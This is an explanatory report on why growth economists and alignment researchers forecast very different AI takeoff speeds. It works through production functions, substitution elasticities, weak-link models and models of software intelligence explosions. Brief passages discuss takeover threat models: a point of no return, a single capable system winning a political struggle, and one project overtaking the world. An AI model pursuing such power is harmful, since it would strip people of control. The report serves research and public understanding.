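# Why economists and alignment researchers reach different conclusions about AI takeoff speed

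## What takeoff speed means and how far apart the forecasts are

AI takeoff is the transition from AI that matters to the economy to AI far beyond human ability. Takeoff speed is how quickly that transition happens, and so how long governments, firms and researchers have to notice problems and respond. Growth economists, who study why economies get richer and how fast, have written a great deal about it. So have alignment researchers, who work on making advanced AI systems do what people intend and on what could happen if that fails. Most of these economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to yearly economic growth over the next decade. Many of the alignment researchers, and many people at AI companies, expect AI to speed up its own development within years, and some expect the whole economy to grow by 30% a year or more.

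*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), by the economist Tom Cunningham, compares the extra yearly growth implied by fourteen published forecasts. They range from 0.07 percentage points, from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, to 30 points, from a model by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Twelve are below 3 points. The other two are Epoch's and an 18% scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh.

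The entries in the column do not all measure the same thing. Some measure output per worker, and others measure only the part of growth that extra workers and machines do not explain. For the United States, the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, puts the same AI effect at 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points on the first measure and 0.25 to 0.6 on the second. The 18% and 30% figures are total growth rates, so the extra growth is a few points smaller. Nobody firmly predicts the 30%. Ege Erdil, the Epoch model's lead author, has said that the model gives this figure under some reasonable settings but that Erdil's own timeline for such growth is longer. Adjusting for all these differences would still leave a large gap between the forecasts.

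AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) draws on much the same literature, gives a range of 0.1 to 30 percentage points, and calculates that the forecasts will be nearly a quadrillion dollars apart by 2035. It applies every growth rate to the US economy, including rates meant for the whole world, so the dollar figure works better as an illustration than as an estimate. The article also puts the gap between Acemoglu and Korinek at 25-fold, but it does so by dividing Korinek's 18% a year by Acemoglu's total gain of 0.71% over ten years. Comparing annual rates gives a ratio above 200.

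### Growth arithmetic

Most people have poor intuitions about compound growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) suggest first deciding how much richer the country will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. If output multiplies by M over T years, the average yearly rate is M^(1/T) − 1. Doubling in 15 years therefore takes growth of 4.7% a year, and a tenfold increase takes 16.6%.

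| Yearly growth | Time to double | Size after 15 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 |
| 100% | 1 year | about 33,000 |

US growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years, as the growth economist Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Researchers usually use "explosive growth" to mean growth about ten times faster. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* gives the common threshold as 30% a year for the world economy, which would double its size every two to three years. Other writers set the threshold at 20%.

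*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sketches three paths for the US economy up to 2030: modest, substantial and extreme. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), Diane Coyle reports their growth rates as 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% and compares them with past growth. The spread of broadband helped lift US growth to around 5% in the late 1990s, so the substantial path has a brief precedent. Coyle likens the extreme path to China's quarter-century of industrialisation. That comparison may understate the extreme path, since Epoch's researchers, quoted by Cunningham, put the peak growth of the East Asian economies in the twentieth century at about 12%.

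### Capability and output

People who argue about takeoff speed may be referring to either AI capability or economic output. Capability growth can be measured, for instance, by the time between AI that could do a fifth of the world's cognitive work and AI that could do all of it. Output is the total of goods and services that the economy produces. The capability measure includes work that AI could do but isn't yet used for. AI Frontiers gives the example of medical images, which AI reads more accurately than most radiologists. A hospital that wants to use it still has to deal with device regulation, malpractice liability, insurance codes and state boards, and until it does, the skill adds very little to GDP.

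Much of the disagreement disappears once each side says whether it is forecasting AI capabilities or economic growth. Moll and Imas describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI. They think the explosion in capabilities that technologists predicted is already under way, and link to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow, as a sign of it. They still regard economic growth above 10% in the next 10 to 15 years as extremely unlikely and call 4 to 5% a more reasonable baseline. Jones similarly readily accepts that capabilities will go on growing very rapidly but expects only a modest addition to economic growth in the medium term, according to *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of Jones's essay. So a new mathematical proof by an AI system does not refute these economists' growth forecasts, nor does a year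 of ordinary GDP figures refute a forecast of superhuman AI.

Older definitions of takeoff speed considered only AI capability. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff as the time from human-level AI to AI that far exceeds it, with minutes to days counting as fast and decades to centuries as slow. In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition based on economic output, in which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year span before it first doubles within a single year. Christiano expects a slow takeoff in this sense because he thinks that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a somewhat worse one that will already have transformed the economy (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

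"Slow" is a misleading word for this kind of takeoff. Output that doubles in four years grows by an average of 19% a year, which is faster than the second-highest entry in Cunningham's list. By Christiano's standard, nearly all the economists on that list are forecasting no takeoff, slow or fast. Alignment researchers have also complained about the word. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* points out that "slow" stands for "smooth", and that a smooth takeoff may well arrive sooner than an abrupt one.

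*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* gives an example of how small the difference between a slow and a fast takeoff can be. Suppose AI substitutes perfectly for people, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Human output stays at 100, while AI output starts at 1.2 and triples every year. Total output then grows by 2% in the first year, 7% in the next, then 20%, 50% and 100%. In the four years before the one-year doubling, it rises from 101 to about 200, just short of double, so this is a fast takeoff. If AI output grew 2.9-fold each year instead, the takeoff would be slow, but someone living through it would hardly notice the difference.

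Daniel Kokotajlo, another alignment researcher, objects to measuring takeoff by economic output at all. In Kokotajlo's view, the point of no return is what matters for safety. This is the moment when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. Faster growth and a point of no return are both effects of AI capabilities, but they may come from different capabilities and after different delays. A single very able system that costs a million dollars a day to run might be enough to win a political struggle, but to speed up the world economy, firms need cheap systems in a great many workplaces, as well as new products and factories. Kokotajlo's historical parallel is European conquest. European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, while growth in world output only picked up strongly around 1850.

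This argument shows that the two dates can be years apart, but not which comes first, as Kokotajlo acknowledges. If Kokotajlo is right, an economist could correctly predict 2.5% annual growth up to 2035, and the forecast would still give no reassurance about safety.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superhuman AI, holds the most extreme version of this view. In the exchange with Christiano, he expects "world GDP to stay on trend up until the world ends abruptly". Part of his reasoning would be familiar to an economist. He says people can already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the wait is bureaucratic, so better design tools will barely raise GDP until some AI is capable enough to get past the bureaucracy. Yudkowsky, the most alarmed person in the debate, may therefore predict almost the same growth over the coming years as the economists who are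 least impressed by AI.

### Who is in each camp

The usual labels roughly sort the forecasts. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas finds economists towards the lower end of Cunningham's list and technologists towards the higher end, with Elon Musk predicting double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months. Moll and Imas collect further examples. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to 10 to 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay *Situational Awareness*, writes of 30% and beyond. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas read that as 100% a year, though a doubling could take longer.

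The forecasts are so far apart that a compromise satisfies neither camp. In Epoch AI's podcast episode *AI in 2040*, a speaker predicted that economists would call a forecast of 10% growth by 2035 insane, and that people in AI would call it insane for being so low. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* gives one reason for the gap. The growth model that Coey reviews is a sensible way to measure how much automation contributed to past growth, but a growth economist would have recognized its components ten years ago. Someone who believes that the last few years of AI progress changed the situation will find little to dispute in the model, but also little reason to change their mind.

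The labels "economist" and "alignment researcher" fit individuals poorly. Korinek, an economist, co-wrote the 18% scenario. The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones have examined whether AI could bring a singularity, in which growth becomes infinite in finite time. Charles Jones calls faster growth from automated intelligence "distinctly possible". Among alignment researchers, Christiano expects a slow takeoff, while Yudkowsky expects no visible acceleration in GDP before takeoff. A person's employer is not a good guide to their views either. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that Google and Anthropic hired three prominent economics professors within about three months. Korinek and Jones published their three scenarios through Anthropic's own research institute. In the survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median AI company employee and the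 median academic economist both forecast growth of 2.5% a year. The labels best describe two habits of reasoning, which some people combine.

### Four ideas from growth economics

Explaining exactly where the two sides disagree requires a little economics. Trammell and Korinek begin *Economic growth under transformative AI* with much the same background before turning to AI.

A production function is a rule that gives output for any amounts of the inputs. A textbook version is

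Y = A K^0.4 L^0.6,

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponent on labour matches labour's share of income, about 60% in the United States. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 32%, because 2^0.4 is 1.32, and the next 32% takes another doubling. Machines pile up and the fixed number of workers holds output back. But suppose machines could do everything that workers do. Then adding machines would amount to adding workers as well, and a doubling of machines would double output. For this reason Moll and Imas say that nothing in standard growth theory confines growth to single digits.

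Growth in total factor productivity, or TFP, is the part of output growth that does not come from increases in capital or labour. If capital grows by 3%, labour by 1% and output by 2.8% in a year, then with the exponents above, capital accounts for 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points of output growth and labour for 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points. The remaining 1.0 point is TFP growth, which reflects better technology and organisation as well as measurement error. Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year is a TFP figure, so it excludes growth from firms buying more equipment in response to AI.

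The elasticity of substitution, which economists write as σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. Precisely, it is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. The same number can describe two tasks instead of two inputs. Imagine an economy with just two tasks, equally important, where AI makes one of them vastly more productive and leaves the other alone. Total output rises by these factors:

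| | One task improves 10-fold | One task improves 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| σ = 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| σ = 2 | 4.3 | 266 |

With σ at 0.5, output can at most double, however good the machines become at their half of the work. Jones and Tonetti call this situation "weak links": σ between tasks is below 1, and the slowly improving tasks limit the total. Jones gives the example of the desktop computer, which provides each of us with 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s but has not made anyone 100 million times more productive. With σ above 1, the abundant input can replace the scarce one, and the limit disappears. The left-hand column shows that the three economies are still fairly close together after a tenfold improvement, so an observer might learn little from a decade of moderate progress about which one they live in.

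Returns to research describe how much technology a given amount of research buys. Economists write the rule linking the two, the idea production function, as

rate of change of A = δ R^λ A^(1−β).

A is again the level of technology, R is research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ measures the gain from adding researchers who work in parallel, and equals 1 if they never duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as technology advances. The returns to research, r, are the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Doubling all the research ever done makes technology four times as good if r is 2, and 41% better if r is 0.5.

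The value of r matters most when technology can itself do research, as AI might. Suppose research effort then grows in proportion to technology, in which case r = λ/β. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. For example, if λ is 1 and β is 0.5, r is 2, and each doubling of technology raises its growth rate by 41%. If β is instead 2, r is 0.5, and each doubling halves the growth rate.

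### The three disputed assumptions

Most of the gap between 0.1 and 30 points comes from three assumptions. The first is whether the elasticity of substitution, σ, between the tasks machines do and the tasks that remain is below 1, and by how much. The second is whether the returns to research, r, are above 1 once AI does the research, and whether AI can supply every input that research needs, including experiments. The third is which work will still need people, and for how long, because machines cannot do it, the law requires a person to sign, or customers prefer a person.

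Other authors divide the question differently. AI Frontiers asks whether AI can do hard tasks, whether institutions will let it, and whether it can automate innovation. This report covers the first two under the role of labour. Moll and Imas list five conditions that must all hold for double-digit growth, including that somebody buys the extra output and that AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy too much of it.

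The three assumptions can also vary separately. In their extreme scenario, Korinek and colleagues get growth of 15% a year by 2030 with a cautious σ of 0.5 and almost no contribution from faster research. Nearly all of that growth comes from assuming that AI will be doing close to half of today's cognitive work by then.

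## Growth theory: when automation makes an economy's growth explode

Growth theory treats labour differently from machines because an economy cannot get more people by investing. Part of this year's output can go into equipment, buildings and computers, which raise next year's output. Economists call such inputs accumulable. Human labour was accumulable when extra food meant that more children survived, but people in rich countries no longer have larger families as they get richer.

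In the textbook economy Y = A K^0.4 L^0.6, investment alone cannot keep output growing. Suppose people invest 20% of output and 5% of the capital stock wears out each year, so that capital grows at 0.2 × Y/K − 0.05. If the capital stock is worth two years of output, Y/K is 0.5 and capital grows by 5%, which raises output by 0.4 × 5 = 2%. Capital is then outgrowing output, so Y/K falls and growth slows. Growth stops when capital is worth four years of output, because all investment then goes into replacing worn-out machines. From then on, only better technology or more people can keep output growing. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives the example of handing out more and more good laptops around the world, which raises output until there is nobody to use the next one.

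### Machines that do all the work

If machines can do everything that workers do, output is proportional to the capital stock, Y = AK, and adding capital no longer lowers output per unit of capital, Y/K. In the example, capital and output both grow by 5% a year for as long as people keep investing. This growth requires no new technology, but it is steady rather than explosive. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, add technical progress to this economy. If A rises by 2% a year, output growth in the example starts at 7% and reaches 17% after 35 years and 37% after 70, because each unit of capital produces more output to reinvest every year.

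How fast growth is at the start depends on what it costs to build a machine that does one worker's job. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, calculate how cheap it would have to be. They take the US capital stock ($70 trillion) and workforce (165 million), hold technology fixed and let investment buy either ordinary capital or AI workers. If v is the share of output that people invest, growth exceeds 30% a year when an AI worker costs less than

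$150,000 × v^(10/7).

To estimate the actual cost, they divide the human brain's estimated computation, 10^15 operations a second, by the number of operations a second that a dollar of AI hardware could perform at 2023 prices. The result is about $15,000 per worker, which passes the test if people invest about 20% of output.

The result depends mostly on the estimate of how much computation the brain does. Growth in this model is proportional to v/c^0.7, where c is the cost of an AI worker, so if the brain does ten times more computation than estimated, growth is 6% instead of 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices in that case, but they expect hardware to become ten or a hundred times more cost-effective over 10 to 20 years. They also leave out the cost of robot bodies, and a spot-welding robot costs around $100,000. The calculation therefore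 makes explosive growth conceivable even without new technology, but it doesn't show how likely that is.

### More workers, more ideas

New ideas make the feedback stronger. Copying a factory, along with its machines and workers, doubles output without requiring new designs, because any number of factories can use the same design at once. If the larger economy also does more research, output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

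Whether increasing returns lead to an explosion depends on the idea production function, with its exponents λ (the gain from parallel research) and β (how fast ideas get harder to find). Output is Y = A K^α, where K now stands for everything that investment can add to, and research spending R is assumed to be a fixed share of output. If output doubles, investment doubles too, and in time so does K. Research spending also doubles, which can sustain the same rate of progress at a level of technology, A, that is 2^(λ/β) times as high. The larger economy can therefore support 2^(α + λ/β) times the original output. If α + λ/β is above 1, output can more than double, so each round of growth makes a larger one possible.

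For the US economy, Erdil and Besiroglu use a λ/β of 0.32, from work by Bloom and colleagues. Today only capital can be accumulated, so α is about 0.4 and the sum of α and λ/β is 0.72. Doubling output then provides enough capital and research to produce only 1.65 times the original output, so the feedback dies away. If machines do all the work, α rises to about 1, the sum is 1.32, and a doubling can support 2.5 times the original output. Any α above 0.68 would be enough for growth to accelerate, because the sum would exceed 1. A λ/β of 0.32 is far too low for technology to accelerate on research alone, but it is enough here because the machines also produce more machines.

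Davidson argues that much of human history worked this way. More ideas meant more food, more food meant more people, and more people had more ideas. World economic growth rose from about 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE to 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Then, from about 1880, families in richer countries became smaller as incomes rose, and growth levelled off. AI workers would restore the missing step in the loop, in which more output leads to more workers. Davidson admits that the ancient data are poor and that a single jump around the industrial revolution fits them too.

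In many of these models, growth becomes infinite at a definite date. If the economy's first doubling takes 20 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years. Critics treat this as a sign that the models are wrong. Davidson replies that every model stops applying at some point, and that these models stop applying well before output becomes infinite but can still be informative until then.

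### Weak links

The economists who expect slower growth use the same ideas about capital and research but describe work differently. Aghion and colleagues, and Jones and Tonetti in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), model production as a set of many tasks. Within a task, a machine can fully replace a worker once it becomes good and cheap enough. Between tasks, σ is below 1, so doing more of one task makes up poorly for a shortage of another.

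The effect is easiest to see in the extreme case where machines become infinitely productive at some tasks. Let X be the output of those tasks and Z the output of all the others. With k = (1−σ)/σ, total output Y follows

Y^(−k) = a X^(−k) + b Z^(−k),

where a and b are constants that set how important each group is. In a competitive economy, the X tasks' share of all spending, s, equals the first term divided by Y^(−k). Now let X go to infinity. Because k is positive, the first term shrinks to zero and only the second is left, which was (1−s) Y^(−k) to begin with. Output therefore rises by a factor of

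(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software makes up about 2% of US output. Jones and Tonetti also consider all work people could do remotely on a computer, which they put at half of labour's pay and so a third of output.

| σ | Infinite software (s = 2%) | Infinite cognitive work (s = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. At that value, a machine that did all of a country's office work instantly and for free would make the country 19% richer (their text rounds this down to 18%). Spread over ten years, that adds less than 2 percentage points to annual growth.

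If σ were 1, the same formula would give infinite output from automating any task. Aghion and colleagues show that in this case output can become infinite in finite time even when machines do only half the tasks in production and half in research. (Philip Trammell later found a mistake in the published proof and supplied a correct one.) With σ below 1, machines have to take over every task.

The weak-link model builds on an observation the economist William Baumol made in 1967, now known as Baumol's cost disease. When productivity rises quickly in one industry, its prices fall, and people spend a smaller share of their income on it and a larger share on industries where productivity hardly rises. Total growth then depends more and more on those slower industries. The economist Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, a review of Davidson's work,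 illustrates this with corn. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of it in 12 hours with a single combine harvester. But farming's share of US output has fallen from about half to a couple of percent, so another such machine would barely raise GDP.

Aghion and colleagues apply the same reasoning to superintelligence. If physical tasks are essential, even unlimited intelligence directly raises output only a little. It could still raise output a great deal indirectly, by finding ways to make physical tasks more productive, but natural laws limit how much some of those tasks can improve. Computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, whereas power stations have become only modestly more efficient and can't improve much further, because thermodynamics limits how much work they can get from heat.

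### Displaced workers

The formula for infinite automation holds Z fixed, so it assumes that people whose work is automated produce nothing afterwards. In practice, many of them would move to the remaining tasks, which would ease the bottleneck. Erdil and Besiroglu allow for this by spreading the freed resources evenly over the remaining tasks, which raises the gain by a factor of 1/(1−s), to (1/(1−s))^(1/(1−σ)).

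Whether workers can move to the remaining tasks makes little difference for software but a very large one for near-complete automation. If only 10% of tasks remain and σ is 0.5, output rises 100-fold if workers move and 10-fold if they don't. At Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, it still rises 27-fold if they move, compared with 2.7-fold if they don't. A 27-fold rise means growth of 39% a year if it takes ten years, and 7% a year if it takes fifty. So a σ of 0.3 does not rule out a period of explosive growth, provided that automation is nearly complete, happens quickly, and leaves people free to move. Erdil and Besiroglu add that assuming infinite productivity overstates the gain. If AI never adds more than nine times the current input to each task, output can't rise more than tenfold.

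Moving has a downside for the workers, though. In the cognitive-work example, the displaced half of the workforce moves into the remaining jobs, which doubles the number of people in them. We assume, optimistically, that the newcomers are as good at these jobs as the people already there. The table below applies the weak-link equation to this case, with today's output and average pay both set to 1.

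| σ | Output, capital unchanged | Average pay, capital unchanged | Average pay, capital doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 0.75 | 4.7 | 3.1 | 5.1 |

At σ = 0.3, output rises by half and average pay falls by more than half. People have become plentiful relative to the machines that do the rest of the work, so the owners of those machines collect the gains. Once investment has doubled the stock of machines, pay is well above its starting level. Weak links therefore protect wages only if capital keeps pace with automation.

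### Three long-run outcomes

Automation doesn't stop at a fixed set of tasks, and Jones and Tonetti work out where it could lead.

Machines may eventually do every task. Output is then proportional to capital again, growth explodes and labour's share of income falls to zero. Wages can stay above zero, but no employer will pay a person more than a machine that does the same job would cost. Erdil and Besiroglu's figures give an idea of how high that limit is. If growth is 30% and people invest 20% of output, capital must be earning 0.3/0.2 = 150% a year, so a $15,000 machine brings in $22,500 a year. That is also the most a worker could earn. Better technology would raise this limit and cheaper machines would lower it, but if neither changed, pay would stay the same while output doubled about every two and a half years. The owners of machines would be rich, and everyone else would depend on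 them or on the government.

Alternatively, a few tasks may always need a person; Jones and Tonetti use 5% as an example. Output still rises a great deal as the other 95% become almost free, but growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the last 5%, which they put at half a percent a year. Nearly all income goes to labour because nothing else is scarce, so the outcome that ends in the slowest growth is also the one where wages are highest relative to profits.

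In the remaining case, the human share of tasks keeps shrinking towards zero but never reaches it. Aghion and colleagues give an example in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Growth settles at a steady 2%, and labour still earns about two-thirds of all income because the few tasks left to people are essential and expensive. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining tasks each year, people concentrate on fewer tasks and their productivity grows by x/(1−σ). With σ at 0.3, growth of 30% would require machines to take over about a fifth of the remaining human work every year. Investment would also have to keep up, because if automation runs too far ahead of it, capital becomes the scarce input and labour's share of income disappears.

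The value of x need not stay constant, because faster growth pays for more research and research speeds up automation. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of this feedback by a number Φ, which is roughly

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1−σ)) / 3%,

where 0.5% is their guess at how fast people improve and 3% is the growth of total output. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. Since 1950, by their measure, American machines have taken over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks a year, which puts Φ at about 1. In the computer industry the figure is about 4%, and Φ is about 2. Slightly below 1, the result is very sensitive. With population growing by 1% a year, the eventual growth rate is 19% if Φ is 0.95 and 9% if it is 0.9. So the weak-link model doesn't rule out explosive growth. What weak links do in it is delay the acceleration, by decades in Jones and Tonetti's simulations.

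All three outcomes depend on which tasks will always need a person, whether because machines can't do them or because customers prefer a person. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that machines can already pour coffee, yet a barista in Washington earns about $17 an hour plus tips because customers with high incomes like being served by a person. Such jobs would keep some income going to workers, but they would hold back growth only if people refused to spend their money on anything else.

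### Is explosive growth a knife-edge result?

The same article calls the explosive forecasts a trivial consequence of "knife-edge dynamics". In the equation Y = A K^α with technology fixed, growth fades if α is slightly below 1, stays constant if α is exactly 1, and accelerates without limit if α is slightly above 1. Nobody can know α that precisely, so the article gives such models little weight.

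The criticism applies to constant growth, which needs an exact value. It is weaker against explosive growth, which only needs α + λ/β to be above 1. With λ/β at 0.32, any α above 0.68 is enough. Davidson applies the same criticism to steady exponential growth, because most models that produce it need some parameter to take an exact value, and economists have struggled to explain why it should. On this view, the steady 2% growth of the past 150 years is the anomaly and may be temporary.

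The article's better argument is that λ/β should fall towards zero as AI researchers multiply, unless there is a major technological breakthrough. If λ/β did fall to zero, any drop in α below 1 would stop the acceleration, and fixed inputs such as land pull α below 1. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of Erdil and Besiroglu's review, replies that these inputs are a long way from running out, since energy use could grow about 1,000-fold and urban land about 100-fold. That leaves room for at most several decades of very fast growth, because at 30% a year output grows 1,000-fold in about 26 years.

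### Benjamin Jones and Davidson on bottlenecks

Benjamin Jones, who worked with Aghion on the weak-link model, thinks 30% growth is very unlikely, partly for historical reasons. Davidson observes that growth has risen tenfold before, so it might do so again. Jones answers that the ratio depends entirely on the starting point, which may have been close to zero, and that growth has actually risen by only about three percentage points. Davidson responds that an economist in 1600 could have used this argument to rule out the growth of the twentieth century. Both points seem right, so history provides little evidence about whether growth could reach 30%.

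Jones's main objection is that more machines cannot improve some things. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but more of them would not get anyone across town faster and might well add to the traffic. Somebody would have to invent a faster way to travel, and research has bottlenecks of its own. If an AI needs a larger particle collider to test its theories, it will have to wait for people to build one. Airlines and pilots would also fight an invention that made them worthless. Davidson grants that politics could cause long delays, but expects a single region that allowed full automation to grow so fast that others would copy it or be left behind.

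Jones says that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson gets a fourfold rise, using a σ of 2/3. In the weak-link formula, Jones's figure corresponds to a σ of about 0.37. Spread over five years, a 50% rise is growth of 8% a year and a fourfold rise is growth of 32% a year, so whether growth explodes depends on which of two unremarkable-looking values of σ is used. Neither figure seems to count the displaced workers and machines. If these moved to the other half of the economy, output would rise threefold with Jones's σ and eightfold with Davidson's.

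Jones and Davidson end the exchange much closer in their views than they started. Jones finds 30% growth for roughly a decade more plausible than 30% growth that lasts, and Davidson agrees that such growth becomes less plausible the longer it continues.

### Criticisms of the weak-link model

The blog Bayesian Investor accepts the weak-link model's structure but rejects its inputs. Jones and Tonetti say people will probably still be doing some tasks for several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The blogger expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, because general-purpose robots will by then work as well as a typical person. The blogger argues that σ will then stop mattering because the weak links will no longer be human.

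This is only half right. A low σ makes any scarce input a bottleneck, and the blogger expects energy to be one. But investment can add power stations, while it can't add people. Growth would then depend on how quickly machines could build whatever was scarce, which might or might not be very fast. The blogger and the two economists disagree far more about robotics than about economics, and growth theory can't settle the date because it can't be used to predict whether a robot will be able to rewire a house in 2030.

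Coey objects to Jones and Tonetti's model itself, in which a new idea improves machines at every task by the same percentage. Real inventors would focus on the most profitable tasks, which under Baumol's cost disease are the bottlenecks. As people spend more of their income on nursing, for example, a firm can earn more from a machine that helps with it. This is a serious gap in the model. Filling it would speed up the model's growth, but by how much depends on whether the hard tasks haven't been automated because nobody has tried or because they really are difficult.

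Coey also suggests adding digital workers as a third input next to capital and labour. This would change the model less than it seems to, because its machines can already replace people completely in any task they are good enough at. A digital worker is just a machine with high productivity at many tasks. Coey's suggestion that machines should also be able to help people with their tasks is stronger. The model assigns each task to either a person or a machine, so a better computer never makes a person better at a human task. But if a nurse with an AI assistant can look after twice as many patients, nursing becomes less of a bottleneck without being automated.

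Finally, the model has a single stock of ideas. Research on AI adds to it in the same way as research on tractors or drugs, and total output funds all research. The model therefore can't represent AI systems improving AI systems long before the rest of the economy has grown enough to pay for that work.

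## Theory of AI research that speeds itself up

Alignment researchers care most about the case in which AI systems improve AI systems. The British statistician I. J. Good set out the idea in 1965, as *RSI Is the New AGI* recounts. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

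Good's reasoning shows that one improvement can lead to another, but not that improvements will come faster and faster. If the next improvement is much harder for each machine to make than the previous one was for its predecessor, the improvements will get further apart.

In a 1996 essay, Yudkowsky supposed that people double the speed of computers every two years, and then computers take over the research. The computers need two years for the first doubling. After that they think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and the fourth takes three. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This arithmetic assumes that later doublings take no more thought than the first, which few economists would accept.

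### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this at length in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky argued that civilisation has accumulated knowledge and tools while the human brain has stayed the same, whereas an AI that rewrote its own code would improve its ability to make further improvements. He thought this process would almost certainly either fizzle out or accelerate sharply, because only a narrow range of diminishing returns would keep it at a pace people could follow. If it accelerated, a single project might overtake the rest of the world in weeks or even hours.

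Hanson replied that earlier accelerations, such as the spread of farming and of industry, involved a great many people. He thought intelligence consists mostly of many separate pieces of knowledge, which no single team can produce alone and which other teams can buy or copy. He still thought the next acceleration could have the world economy doubling every month or faster, with many firms and countries sharing in the growth. The two disagreed more about whether one project could get far ahead of everyone else than about how fast growth could become.

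In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky restated the problem in terms of returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking ability a system gains by using its thinking to improve itself. His main evidence came from evolution. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size in about three million years. Large brains need a lot of food, so natural selection would probably have stopped enlarging them if each increase had brought much less benefit than the one before.

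This is some evidence that a somewhat better brain remains worth having. It is little evidence of how hard the next improvement is to find, because natural selection searches for improvements completely differently from a researcher. Yudkowsky did not estimate the returns himself but hoped that others would build formal models.

### The argument in economists' equations

Davidson and several co-authors have since built them. Eth and Davidson (2025) give the clearest statement in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. They imagine AI systems that can do everything a remote worker at a leading AI company can do, from choosing research questions to training the next model. They then hold the stock of chips fixed and ask whether better software alone could keep AI progress accelerating. Software here includes everything except the hardware: the network's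 design, the training method, the data, and the tools that surround a finished model.

The supply of chips would not stay fixed in practice, but new chip factories take years to build, so an explosion that does not need them could happen much sooner. It would also be harder to regulate, because most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking computer hardware, which would reveal little about progress that came from software.

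The model is the idea production function from the start of this report. Dividing it by A gives the growth rate of technology:

growth rate of A = δ R^λ A^(−β).

Human research effort grows only as fast as companies can hire. AI research effort grows with A itself, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting R in proportion to A turns the equation into

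growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β).

Growth speeds up as A rises if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1. With λ = 1 and r = 1.2, β is 0.83, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.17 = 1.12 and takes 11% less time than the one before. With λ = 1 and r = 0.8, β is 1.25 and each doubling takes 19% longer than the one before. The table below assumes the first doubling takes a year.

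| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Total for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14.3 months | 57 months | 25 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient. An r of 1.2 technically produces infinite technology in a little over nine years, but for most of that time it would feel like brisk, steady progress, so Yudkowsky's narrow range is wider than it sounds. A smaller λ makes the acceleration more gradual. With λ = 0.5 and the same r, each doubling is only 6% shorter than the one before.

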